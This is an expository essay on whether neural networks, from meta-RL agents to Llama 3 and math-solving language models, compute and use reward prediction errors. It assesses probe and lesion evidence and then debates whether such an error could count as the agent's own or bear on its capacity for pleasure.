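Researchers often study what a network's activations contain by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from them. A probe may be able to predict the reward prediction error from a hidden state even if the network doesn't compute that error, because the error is a simple combination of other quantities. If the hidden state contains those quantities, the probe can combine them itself.

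### What a probe can read

Suppose the hidden state h contains the latest reward, the value of the situation the network has just left and the value of the one it has just reached. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose it can read all three quantities, using weights a for the reward, b for the new value and c for the old value. Then

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) = (a + γb − c)·h

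The reward prediction error δ is another weighted sum of the same activations, so a linear probe can decode it too, whether or not any part of the network subtracts one value from another.

The argument requires the network to remember its previous value, which it may not need for anything else. But it doesn't have to keep a separate copy. Take the single unit from the start, whose estimate follows the rule h(new) = 0.9 × h(old) + 0.1 × r. If another unit holds the latest reward, rearranging the rule gives

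r − h(old) = (r − h(new)) / 0.9

When a reward of 1 raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.64, the learning rate is 0.1. Subtracting the new estimate from the reward and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, the correct error. This works even though the old estimate is gone, because it can be calculated from the reward and the new estimate.

An imperfect match with δ is weaker evidence still, because prediction errors tend to correlate with rewards. Suppose an arm's payoff probability p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a network has learned it exactly. Across many such arms, the reward r has a variance of 1/4. The error, r − p, has a variance of 1/6, and its covariance with the reward is also 1/6. A unit that only copied the reward would therefore correlate with the prediction error at √(2/3), or about 0.82.

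A quantity may play no part in a network's choices even if a probe can decode it accurately. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found an example in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in a sequence draw on information from earlier ones, and the network carries no hidden state from step to step. Fang and Rajan trained theirs to pick the best move in an unfamiliar maze, given a record of earlier wandering through it.

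In 5 × 5 grid mazes, a probe could read the value of the current position accurately, but it did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves the maze allowed. The network's activations also contained its position and the angle to the goal, and cutting the second layer's attention to records near either end of the route made its choices worse. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network worked out the direction of the goal and moved that way. In mazes with branching paths, the probe could read value only within two or three steps of the goal, so those values couldn't guide the network from farther away. If a network doesn't use its apparent values, an error that a probe constructs from them is weak evidence of how the network learns.

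### Tests of use

A better test of whether a component carries δ is to measure how its activity depends on each term in the formula. The activity should rise with the reward, rise γ times as much with the new value, and fall as much with the old value as it rises with the reward. The dopamine recordings of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues passed a version of this test. Removing the influence of all three terms and examining the remainder wouldn't work, because nothing of δ would be left. The component should be one that the analyst found without using δ, such as an individual unit, because a probe trained to predict δ would have the right proportions as a result of its training.

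A *lesion*, an intervention that switches off or fixes one component of a network's activity, can test whether later processing depends on that component. To be evidence about learning, the lesion should impair learning and not just performance. Suppose a network with frozen weights has learned that the left lever gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the right lever 20 per cent. Researchers then hold the component at its average level whenever an outcome arrives. If the component carries the error, the network should keep preferring the left lever, because its stored estimates are intact, but it should fail to adjust when the levers' reward rates swap. If its choices become random at once, the lesion has damaged something else.

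Cutting off the reward signal would also stop the network from learning and leave its existing preferences unchanged. The lesion therefore has to leave the reward readable elsewhere in the network. Even then, it shows only that the component carries something the network needs for learning.

Reversing the component's sign can show whether the network treats it as an error. Suppose a network expects 0.8, receives 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1. The error is −0.3, so the estimate should fall to 0.77. If the component carries the error, flipping its sign should raise the estimate to 0.83. If it carries the reward instead, flipping its sign turns 0.5 into −0.5, and the estimate should fall to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 0.8) = 0.67. Positive but disappointing rewards are useful here because the estimate should rise in one case and fall in the other. A component that carried a signed change in belief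 could also pass this test, so researchers would also need the earlier comparison between a new arm and a familiar one.

A network can learn from reward and still fail all these tests if, like the single unit, it has no separate error to lesion or reverse.

### Errors written into a transformer's layers

One kind of trained network does contain the error explicitly. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with a simplified form of attention to estimate values on many randomly generated tasks, using TD errors to adjust the weights. (This Wang is Jiuqi Wang of the University of Virginia, not the lead author of the DeepMind studies.) After the researchers froze the weights, the network's estimates for new tasks still improved as it received longer records of situations and rewards.

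The researchers proved that, with certain weights, each layer of such a network performs one round of TD learning on the whole record. In their experiments, training consistently led to weights of this kind, even though the network could have implemented other methods. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the update from one layer to the next as

w(next layer) = w + Σ (r + γV(next) − V(now)) × φ

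Here the sum runs over every step in the record, φ is a list of numbers describing a situation, w is a list of adjustable values, and V is the weighted sum w·φ. The network's actual weights stay fixed, so w is only implicit in how the activations change from layer to layer.

The expression in brackets is δ, which the network holds as an activation. Each step of the record occupies one column of the input, and the bottom entry of that column starts as the reward. The layers change only these bottom entries. After each layer, the entry equals that step's prediction error under the current value estimate, and the next layer uses this error to correct the estimate.

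Suppose the record consists of three pulls of one lever, which paid 1, 1 and 0. Ignore later rewards, and let each layer move the estimate by half the average error. The estimate starts at 0, so the errors start at 1, 1 and 0:

| After | Estimate | Errors for the three pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 |
| Layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 |

With more layers, the estimate approaches 0.67, where the errors average zero. Reversing the sign of the three starting entries would change the first estimate from 0.33 to −0.33. This is a represented error by the definition given earlier.

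This shows that training on TD errors can produce a network that computes and uses such errors itself. But the input layout made the subtraction easy, since each column contained a situation, the discounted description of the next one and the reward between them. The network also only estimated values and made no choices. The proof that TD training tends to preserve these weights covers a single layer and does not guarantee that training will reach them. Each layer also recalculates an error for every step in the record, whereas dopamine neurons respond to each event once, as it happens.

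### An error-like feature in Llama

Large language models are much harder to analyze this way, because nobody can read an algorithm directly from their billions of weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B. They gave it a text version of the two-step task, with a record of earlier rounds in the prompt. In each round, the model picked left or right, saw an apple or an orange, picked again and received points. Nothing was random, so the same two picks always earned the same points unless the researchers changed the rules.

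Llama scored well above chance over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random picks, and often found the best sequence. A smaller version with 8 billion weights stayed roughly at chance. Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it by δ, fitted the large model's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, with a misfit score of 2,729 against 2,864. Llama therefore seemed to consider later points when making its first pick, which never earned any by itself.

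Llama represents each word or word fragment as 8,192 numbers, which it revises through 80 successive blocks. Individual numbers often mix several meanings, so Demircan and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each block, a separate network that reconstructs the numbers from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders' training did not use δ. They then searched the resulting features for the one that best matched the errors of the fitted Q-learning model, and found it in block 34 (correlation r = 0.58). In the runs they plotted, both this feature and the Q-learning error jumped when an unexpected situation or reward appeared.

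This correlation alone doesn't show that the feature carries an error, since a feature that only copies the reward can correlate even more strongly with δ in a simple bandit. The researchers also averaged the Q-learning model's error over the last four transitions because this matched Llama's choices and activations well. They did not report how much the feature depended separately on reward, old value and new value.

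Demircan and colleagues also switched the feature off before each choice, by setting it to 0 in the autoencoder and replacing the activations in block 34 with the resulting reconstruction. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices fit Q-learning less well. The fit did not get worse when they instead switched off the feature in that block that had the lowest correlation with δ. This is good evidence that Llama uses whatever information the feature carries.

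The lesion covered every choice throughout the task, however, so it doesn't separate learning from performance. Llama might have learned less from its points, or it might have learned as much but used what it learned badly. A lesion that began only after Llama had found the best sequence could help distinguish these possibilities.

Features in this kind of autoencoder can't be negative, so if one feature represents both good and bad surprises, "no error" must correspond to some level above zero, like the resting firing rate of a dopamine neuron. Setting the feature to 0 might then signal a large negative error before every choice instead of removing the error. Holding it at its average level would be a cleaner test.

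Demircan and colleagues also fixed the feature at −10, below any level it could normally reach. Features in later blocks then correlated less well with Q-learning's values and errors, which shows that later processing depends on the feature. But this was not a sign-flip test, which Llama would pass only if it lowered its estimate of a choice after a better-than-expected reward and raised it after a worse-than-expected one. The researchers did not report such a reversal.

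### Predicting another learner's moves

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents as they learned to cross a 5 × 5 grid. An agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step. Llama's predictions improved as it saw more of an agent's moves, possibly because it memorized common sequences. But it predicted the same moves better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so the rewards also helped.

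The autoencoders found features that correlated more strongly with the agents' TD errors than the feature in the two-step task had. Demircan and colleagues switched off four of these features, each from a different block and with a correlation of at least 0.75. This made Llama significantly worse at predicting the moves, while switching off the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect. Switching off the four highly correlated features also reduced how closely later features matched the agents' values and errors.

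These results make it more plausible that Llama uses information about errors, but the errors in this task belong to the agents, since Llama did not move through the grid or receive the rewards. Tracking what a learner expects and when those expectations fail helps to predict its behavior. The lesion also made Llama's predictions less accurate in general, so again it doesn't show that learning specifically failed.

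Demircan and colleagues found similar signals in a task without rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk among 15 linked points and had to predict the next word. TD learning can estimate how often each point will come up in the future, so the error here concerns expected visits instead of expected reward. Some features correlated much better with this error (up to 0.60) than with a simpler measure of surprise (up to 0.18). Switching off the best one lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent, where about 25 per cent was the best possible. But features matching the error soon reappeared in later blocks, so Llama either carried the same information elsewhere or could recompute it.

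A feature that resembles a TD error is not necessarily about reward. Demircan and colleagues suggest that TD learning may help a language model build more general models of a task, which would explain why training on text could produce it. They acknowledge that they tested only one family of models, that their autoencoders work only for the task used to train them, and that they have not identified the circuits that compute the features.

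### "Dopamine neurons" in models that solve math problems

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in models that solved math problems and received no rewards in the prompt. The researchers counted a correct final answer as a reward of 1, so the value at any point was the model's chance of answering correctly. If one paragraph of reasoning raised that chance from 0.3 to 0.7, the prediction error was about +0.4.

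The researchers estimated these errors by sampling and trained probes to predict them from the activations in each layer. Then they removed the activations each probe weighted least. The probes worked about as well with a small fraction of their inputs, and the researchers named the remaining inputs "dopamine neurons". In their examples, one of these, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

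The probes' predictions matched the estimated errors only weakly overall. In a model with 7 billion weights, their rank correlation averaged 0.281 across all layers and three training runs, counting only steps with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.152.

The decodability argument applies directly to these probes, because Xu and colleagues trained them on the errors themselves. They also subtracted each neuron's average over the whole response before averaging its activity within paragraphs, which may have made a value look like an error. Suppose a neuron encodes only the current chance of success, which is 0.3 for two paragraphs and 0.8 for the next two. Subtracting the average of 0.55 leaves −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 and +0.25. The only large error is positive and occurs in the third paragraph, just as the neuron becomes positive. If the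 chance had fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, both would have been negative there. The neuron would therefore look somewhat like an error signal at the steps with large errors, although the network never compared one value with another.

The lesions targeted "value neurons", which the researchers had found with a separate probe for the chance of success. They set the top 1 per cent of these neurons in a single layer to zero. For comparison, they tried several other kinds of unusual activation, including "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after lesions in layer 2 of the 7-billion-weight model. MATH500 and GSM8K contain math problems, and ARC contains science questions.

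| Lesion | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

Switching off a random 1 per cent of neurons in the same layer hardly affected the MATH500 score. Switching off value neurons did more damage in some other layers, and in layer 5 it left only 1.2 per cent of answers correct. A model that loses only its estimate of success should still be able to do algebra, so the drop suggests that these neurons also carry other information the model needs. The experiment measured performance and did not test learning from reward.

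Xu and colleagues do not report switching off the dopamine neurons. In the closest experiment, they set the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers to zero and observed neuron 1,517. Its peaks and troughs moved, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. This shows that the neuron's activity depends on the value neurons or on processing they support, but not that the model's reasoning depends on neuron 1,517.

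The researchers also used the error probes to guide a model's answers. At each paragraph break, the model produced four possible continuations, and an outside program kept the one the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this gave 72.3 per cent correct answers on MATH500, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random. The probe's output clearly contains useful information, but this is still a computed error in the sense defined earlier, because the outside program is what uses it.

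Xu and colleagues caution that their "neurons" are coordinates selected by supervised probes, not types of cell, and that the analogy with brains does not establish "a biological correspondence". They describe the lesion results as preliminary. Possible confounds include unusually large activations and probes that give different results across samples of a model's reasoning. The researchers also credit an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

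### The missing experiment in recurrent networks

These language models differ from meta-RL networks in how they acquired any ability to learn from reward. Training by reward sets a meta-RL network's weights, whereas Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict the next word. The main models in Xu and colleagues' study also learned from text first, and were then trained by reward on problems with checkable answers. That later training does not seem to have created the value neurons. The top 1 per cent of neurons before and after it had an overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.005 expected from random selection.

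A transformer can attend to every reward in its prompt when it makes a choice, so it can compare or average them without having updated anything when they arrived. A recurrent network can use a past outcome only if it stored information about it in its hidden state when the outcome arrived. Evidence of a prediction error in one kind of network therefore doesn't transfer easily to the other.

No one appears to have published a study that lesions or reverses a reward prediction error computed inside a recurrent meta-RL network. The DeepMind group's simulation of the risky lever comes close, but there the program calculated the error and fed it to the actor. Kim and colleagues altered activity that a recurrent network had produced itself, but that activity tracked the probability of a reversal, and the network had learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

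Lesioning a recurrent network fitted to an animal's or a person's choices would not fill this gap either. The lesion is evidence about the network, which may predict the choices by different means than the animal or person used to make them. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) similarly warns that if a fitted model predicts people's choices almost as well without information about rewards, it doesn't follow that the people relied little on rewards.

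The experiment should be feasible in meta-RL because the networks are small. The DeepMind group analyzed one with 48 units, so researchers could hold each unit's activation fixed when an outcome arrives, then do the same for all 1,128 pairs. Each time, they could test whether the network still received the reward and kept its existing preferences but stopped revising them. If the error is spread across many units, they would have to alter a pattern of activity instead, which would be harder. And if the network works like the single unit, with the reward and old estimate feeding directly into the new estimate, any lesion that stops it learning would also disrupt one of those quantities.

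## What makes an error signal the agent's own

Lesioning an error signal inside a recurrent network would show whether the network uses it. But the training program's error also affects the network, which would have learned nothing without it. If an error in the activations can belong to the network while the training error does not, then having an effect on the network is not enough to make an error the network's own.

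### The case against the training loss

Some people who write about whether AI systems could feel pleasure or displeasure argue that training signals can't be part of such feelings. They start from functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its causal role, whatever material the system consists of. On a precise version of this view, a physical system has a certain mind if we can group its physical states so that they lead to one another in the same pattern as the states of a certain abstract machine. The argument then goes as follows:

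1. Whatever makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant lies somewhere in that pattern of states.
2. A trained agent's mind, if it has one, is the machine that turns observations into actions, which is the network with its activations.
3. In ordinary training by reward, a separate program calculates the reward and the gradient, and the network does not.
4. The resulting update changes which state follows which, but it isn't itself one of the states.
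5. So neither the reward nor the gradient is part of the agent's pleasure or displeasure.

The single unit that tracks a lever's payoff illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a training program changes the unit's weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15. A reward of 1 now takes the unit's activation from 0.6 to 0.66 instead of 0.64. The error that the program calculated changed how the unit behaves, but none of the unit's activations is that error.

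Defenders of the argument compare reward to coffee. Suppose you drink coffee only while doing your morning stretches, and after some weeks you enjoy stretching even without it. The coffee has changed what you enjoy without ever being part of the system that produces your enjoyment.

The comparison works for reward but not for δ. Coffee changes your tastes through something that happens inside you when you drink it. On the standard theory of dopamine, this would include a burst of firing by dopamine neurons when the coffee is better than expected, and the burst would change your synapses. The coffee corresponds to the reward, and the burst to the outer-loop δ. The burst happens inside you, so the example doesn't show that an error that changes connections must be external.

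A trained network may itself search for good actions or learn which ones are good, as a meta-RL network does. Researchers call such a learned optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*. If it evaluates its options or its results, those evaluations are activations, so steps 3 and 4 of the argument don't exclude them.

But a mesa-optimizer need not receive any evidence about how well it is doing. For example, a language model that searched internally for the most probable way to finish a sentence would be an optimizer and would score its candidates, but it would never observe an outcome that showed a score was wrong. The argument therefore shows where an agent could have an error signal of its own, without establishing that it has one.

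The argument's original defender went further and proposed that valence is the way an outer process, such as evolution, conveys its built-in evaluations to a conscious optimizer it has produced. Evolution can make the sight of a bear frightening, but the nearest cover is in a different place each time, so the animal has to plan its own escape. The defender no longer endorses the original version of the theory, and now thinks it gives a necessary condition for valence but not a sufficient one. If so, finding a learned optimizer inside a network would not show that the network feels anything, though the absence of one would still count against the network having feelings.

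### Five requirements

Being inside the network is not enough to make a signal the agent's own error, because most activations are not errors of any kind. The definition of a represented error given earlier asks for more, and it helps to split it into separate requirements:

1. The signal is a state of the running system.
2. Later processing depends on it.
3. Its sign steers the change in behavior.
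4. It is distinct from reward and from value.
5. It is about a mismatch between the system's own estimate and what happened.

The first requirement concerns where the signal is present, regardless of where it originates. Touching a hot pan hurts, even though the warning reaches your brain from nerve endings in your skin. If you learn that the metal in your hand is radioactive, your brain works out the danger for itself, but nothing hurts. So a signal can count as a system's own even if it comes from outside the part that makes decisions. Similarly, a δ that one network helps to calculate can become a state of another.

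The second requirement excludes errors that an observer can decode from the activations but that nothing in the network uses.

The third depends on the distinction between signed and unsigned errors. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, a signed error indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, while an unsigned error indicates only how surprising it was, and the brain processes the two at least partly with separate neural machinery. If a learner expects 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 produce signed errors of +0.5 and −0.5 but the same unsigned error, 0.5. The unsigned error could make the learner adjust its expectation faster, but it doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower it.

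An error signal's effects determine its sign, since a network could just as well represent better-than-expected rewards with negative activations. Suppose researchers trained a second network on the same levers but gave it 1 − r as its reward input, while the training program still used r. The second network would learn to repeat actions that were followed by an input of 0. Training therefore determines whether an input of 1 makes a network more or less likely to repeat an action.

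The fourth requirement is easiest to see with rewards of different sizes. A reward of 0.5 produces an error of −0.3 if the learner expected 0.8, and +0.2 if it expected 0.3. A reward of 1 also produces an error of +0.2 if the learner expected 0.8. A signal that copies the reward would have the same value in the first two cases, where the errors differ, and different values in the last two, where the errors are equal.

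### An error about an estimate

The fifth and most philosophical requirement comes from *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (Shea, 2014), which argues that the brain's reward prediction errors represent something about other representations.

Shea counts a signal as meta-representational if the conditions for it to be correct, or for the system to have carried it out, involve the content of another representation. Saying that a weather forecast was three degrees too high meets this criterion because it concerns what was forecast, whereas saying that the forecast is in blue ink does not. An animal doesn't need the concept of a representation to have such a signal, just as it doesn't need the concept of an edge to have neurons that detect edges.

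Shea applies this test to a simple actor-critic model. The agent stores an expected reward for each action and favors actions with higher expected rewards. After acting, it uses δ to correct the expected reward for that action. The model leaves out delayed rewards, so δ has no term for the value of the next situation.

In Shea's account, δ has two kinds of content. Its indicative content is that the current feedback differs by a certain amount from the agent's estimate of the average reward for an action. Its imperative content is that the estimate should "be revised upwards or downwards proportionately". If the agent expects a reward of 0.6 and receives nothing, δ is −0.6. The indicative content is then that the feedback fell 0.6 short of the estimate, and the imperative content is to lower the estimate in proportion.

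To explain why δ helps the agent, we have to mention the agent's estimate, although a skeptic could reply that δ is only about the world, because the lever gave less than it usually does. The two readings predict different errors when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a lever gives varying amounts that average 0.9, the agent's estimate is 0.6, and the next reward is 0.8. The reward is 0.2 above the estimate, so the prediction error is +0.2 and raises the estimate to 0.62, closer to the true average. A signal that compared the reward with the true average would be −0.1, and the same learning rule would lower the estimate to 0.59.

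Ross Pain and Stephen Mann make a more general case in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*. They use a theory in which a sender passes a signal to a receiver, and the two share a function. The receiver can't observe some fact that matters to its success, but it can adjust its behavior to the signal. If doing so makes it more successful, the theory explains the improvement by a relation between the signal and the fact, and this relation gives the signal its content. For a prediction error, the fact is the size of the gap between a prediction and the input that follows, and the receiver is whatever revises its estimates in response.

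Pain and Mann also specify that, in a system with a model of the world, such an error concerns the prediction, not the model that produced it. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.9 to a lever being in its good state, and so predicts a reward of 0.82. If no reward comes, the error of −0.82 measures how far the reward fell short, but not whether the lever has changed state or the network was unlucky. A network that tracks latent states would still have to infer which had happened, so even a genuine reward prediction error might play only a small part in how it learns.

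### Five candidates

The table applies the requirements to five signals, with the agent's boundary drawn around the network that acts.

| Candidate | State of the running system | Later processing depends on it | Sign steers behavior | Distinct from reward and value | About a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-loop δ | No | Only through weight changes | Only through weight changes | Yes | Yes, but in the training program |
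| δ calculated from value outputs | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, but for the researchers |
| δ fed to an actor | Yes | Yes | Yes, but altered rewards could do the same | Yes as an input, unclear in use | Yes by design, unclear in use |
| Belief update | Possibly | Yes | Steers the belief, but not by better or worse | Depends on how the network stores the belief | No |
| Feature in Llama | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Unclear |

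The δ calculated from value outputs is the weakest candidate for the agent's own error signal, although it is the one that closely resembles dopamine recordings. In Pain and Mann's terms, it can't be a signal in the network because it has no receiver there.

The actor receives δ as an input. In the simulation of the risky lever, altering δ changed the actor's choices, but altering the reward could have had the same effect. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also gave networks δ instead of the reward in their other five simulations, and the networks behaved much as before. δ can therefore inform a network about reward in many tasks, which makes it harder to tell from behavior whether a network that receives δ treats it as an error.

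Applying Shea's argument to this actor raises a further problem. δ concerns an estimate that belongs to the critic. While the weights are frozen, the critic revises its estimates through its own activations, using the reward it receives directly, and δ goes only to the actor. So δ measures a mismatch, but nothing uses it to correct the estimate that was wrong. If δ has imperative content for the actor, that content is closer to "choose this less often" than to "lower this estimate". The actor might keep its own estimate and use δ to correct it, but nobody has looked for such an estimate.

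Like a reward prediction error, a belief update has a sign. But when exactly one of two levers is good, a win on the left and a loss on the right both raise the probability that the left lever is the good one. The sign of the update therefore shows which hypothesis became more likely, not whether the agent won or lost.

Whether the update is distinct from reward depends on how the network stores its belief. If it stores log odds, every reward adds the same amount, so the update is only a rescaled copy of the reward. If it stores a probability, the update shrinks as the network becomes more certain. In both cases the update is the revision itself, whereas an error signals a mismatch and prompts a revision.

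The feature that Demircan and colleagues switched off in Llama meets the first two requirements, but they did not test whether its sign steers Llama's estimates. A control experiment in their grid task gives a reason not to assume that it does. Swapping the plus and minus signs of all the rewards in the prompt affected Llama's predictions of another agent's moves less than removing the rewards did. The rewards may have helped Llama mainly by distinguishing the goal from other squares, whichever sign marked it. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment changed the prompt and not the feature.

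The grid task also shows why the fifth requirement specifies the system's *own* estimate, since the errors in that task belonged to other agents. A person who watches a friend open a disappointing present may accurately represent the friend's prediction error without having been wrong themselves.

The small transformers that Jiuqi Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained to estimate values meet all five requirements. But those networks took no actions, so the only behavior the error affected was their value estimate.

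### If the trainer is part of the system

The outer-loop δ fails the first requirement only because of where the table places the agent's boundary. Functionalism does not determine where that boundary belongs, because the network alone implements one abstract machine and the network together with its training program implements a larger one.

In the larger machine, the outer-loop δ meets all five requirements. The program holds δ in memory until the weights have been adjusted, and the sign of δ steers the network's later choices through that adjustment. The mismatch that δ measures now lies within the system. Shea's argument fits this δ better than the δ fed to the actor, because the program also uses this one to correct the value estimate that was wrong. The DeepMind group's training method, like Shea's model, is a form of actor-critic learning.

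A comparison with animals gives a reason to count the training program as part of the agent. On the standard theory, dopamine neurons also affect learning by changing connections, yet they are part of the animal. If an error that works only by changing connections can't be an agent's own, then on that theory a rat's dopamine signal isn't the rat's own. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, dopamine neurons lie outside the prefrontal network and train it. The artificial network therefore corresponds to part of a brain, and the network plus its training program corresponds to something closer to the whole brain.

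Removing a learning mechanism often has little effect once an animal has learned the task. When Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice, the mice performed about as well as before, but that plasticity is still part of the mouse. So a defender of the narrower boundary can't exclude the training program just because deleting it after training would leave the network's behavior unchanged.

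The difference in timing seems a weak reason to separate the two, because it is only a difference of degree. Dopamine neurons respond within a fraction of a second, while the DeepMind group's program processed long runs of steps at once. But a designer could update the weights after every step, and it would be odd if the error became the agent's own at some particular update speed.

A better way to draw the boundary is to ask what the system needs for the behavior we are trying to explain. If it can't learn without continual weight changes, the program that makes those changes is part of how it learns. TD-Gammon, the early backgammon program, had no other way to improve its estimates, so it is reasonable to count its training error as belonging to the learning system. A meta-RL network can still learn which lever is better when its weights are frozen, so the training program plays no part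 in that learning. The answer is mixed while a meta-RL network is still in training, because it learns about the current levers through its activations and about levers in general through its weights. Only the slower learning, through the weights, involves the outer-loop δ.

The claim that a training loss is *never* the agent's own is too strong. It assumes a particular boundary around the agent, and that assumption is doubtful for a system that learns only through its weights. But wherever we draw the boundary, there is no outer-loop error once the weights are frozen and the training program has stopped. If a meta-RL network has an error of its own during testing, that error must be in the activations or in some other part of the running model, such as the subtraction that supplies δ to an actor.

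### If a person wrote the code

The argument also includes a contrast between evaluations that emerge inside a trained network and those imposed from outside. Critics have questioned whether emergence matters. Suppose programmers wrote by hand an algorithm equivalent to the one that human genes build, and ran it. If functionalism is right, the program would have whatever pleasures and pains a human brain has. But no outer loop would have trained it, so it would not be a mesa-optimizer. We could call the programmers its outer loop, but then every optimization algorithm that people have written would be a mesa-optimizer, which would make the term almost meaningless.

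The objection also applies to the weaker version of the argument. If a hand-written mind could feel pleasure, then a *learned* inner optimizer is not necessary for pleasure. The argument's original defender accepts that such processing could arise in hand-written systems, and that an ideal test would depend only on what is inside a system, not on how it came about. The weaker version would survive the objection only if it required the running system to do some optimizing of its own, however that system was produced.

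AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an example of optimization that did not emerge from training. It evaluates possible moves with a search procedure that people wrote, which uses trained networks. These evaluations guide its play as directly as they would if training had also produced the search procedure.

By the same reasoning, the fact that programmers wrote the subtraction doesn't count against the simulation of the risky lever. If we treat the critic, the subtraction and the actor as one model, that model calculates an error while its weights are frozen. Whether the actor uses it as an error depends on weights that, unlike the subtraction, were produced by training.

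Emergence still matters as evidence, because a subtraction of this kind that a programmer built in doesn't show that training by reward favors such errors. If researchers found one in a network that nobody had designed to contain it, and showed that learning depended on it, they would have reason to think that training by reward does favor them.

Theories of content disagree about whether a signal's content depends on the system's history. In Pain and Mann's account, a signal has content only if its sender and receiver have functions, which can come from natural selection, reinforcement learning or explicit design. A rat's habit of pressing a lever, for example, has a function because earlier presses brought food. On this account, training and hand-coding can equally give an error signal content. If a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network, its activations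 and choices would be identical, but its signals would have no content because no process had selected them for their effects.

This verdict conflicts with the functionalism behind the original argument, which has to treat the two networks as the same. The philosopher Cameron Buckner avoids the conflict by basing content on an agent's ability to detect its own misrepresentations through prediction errors, instead of on its evolutionary or learning history. The accidental network would have this ability if the trained one did. But the theory might have trouble with a network that adds up log odds and never compares an outcome with an expectation, since such a network can revise a false belief without detecting that the belief was false. Somebody has trained or designed every network that researchers study, so the accidental case is mainly a test of the theories.

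Hand-written code also shows how small the difference between having and lacking an error signal can be. Suppose two programs track a lever's average payoff. One keeps a running total and divides it by the number of pulls, much like the learner that only counts wins and losses. The other stores the average and corrects it by a fraction of each prediction error.

The two programs always give the same estimates, but only the second contains a prediction error, and tidying the code could turn either into the other. A functionalist who thinks every detail of a system's causal structure matters can accept that this difference is relevant to the mind. One who cares only about the broad pattern of inputs, outputs and main internal states would probably treat the programs as the same. So anyone who thinks it matters morally whether an agent has an error of its own needs the more detailed kind of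 functionalism, and must also accept that rewriting one line of a program could remove the error without changing anything the agent does.

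## What theories of valence as prediction error imply for these networks

Theories that link pleasure or happiness to prediction error can have different implications for the same frozen meta-RL network. One of them applies to any agent that estimates value, even if nothing calculates the error δ. Others require the agent to represent the error or learn from it. Much of the evidence for a link comes from people's reports of their own happiness.

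### What people report

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants used a slider to report how happy they were at that moment. The researchers modeled each answer as a constant plus a sum over earlier trials, with a trial k steps back contributing

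γᵏ × (w₁ × certain reward + w₂ × expected value of the gamble + w₃ × RPE)

Here γ is a forgetting factor, not the discount factor used earlier. If the person took the certain reward, the two gamble terms were zero, and if the person gambled, the certain-reward term was zero.

All three weights were positive on average, and the weight for prediction errors was larger than the weight for expected values. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so an outcome five trials back had 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the influence of the latest one. The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the start. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT's replication database lists a preregistered 2021 replication of *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* that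 mostly confirmed the results.

In that game, people could see the odds and had nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed a randomly chosen prize for each car, but people had to learn each car's chance of winning. Suppose someone bets on a car they think has a 0.8 chance of winning, and it wins. The prediction error about winning is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 whatever the prize. The reward prediction error is 10 − 8 = +2 for a prize of 10 points and 50 − 40 = +10 for a prize of 50.

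Reported happiness followed the prediction error about winning more closely than the reward prediction error (RPE). Only the error about winning helped people learn, because the prizes were random. Mood may therefore depend on whichever error drives learning, which need not be the RPE. In a bandit where every win is worth 1, the two errors are equal, so most of the meta-RL experiments could not distinguish between them.

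### Happiness as the TD error

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define an agent's happiness at each step as the TD error, δ, computed from its own value estimates. They distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they equate with the reward r. One of their reasons is that adding 10 to every reward would give the agent far more reward without changing which actions are best, and δ would be the same as before once the agent's value estimates had adjusted.

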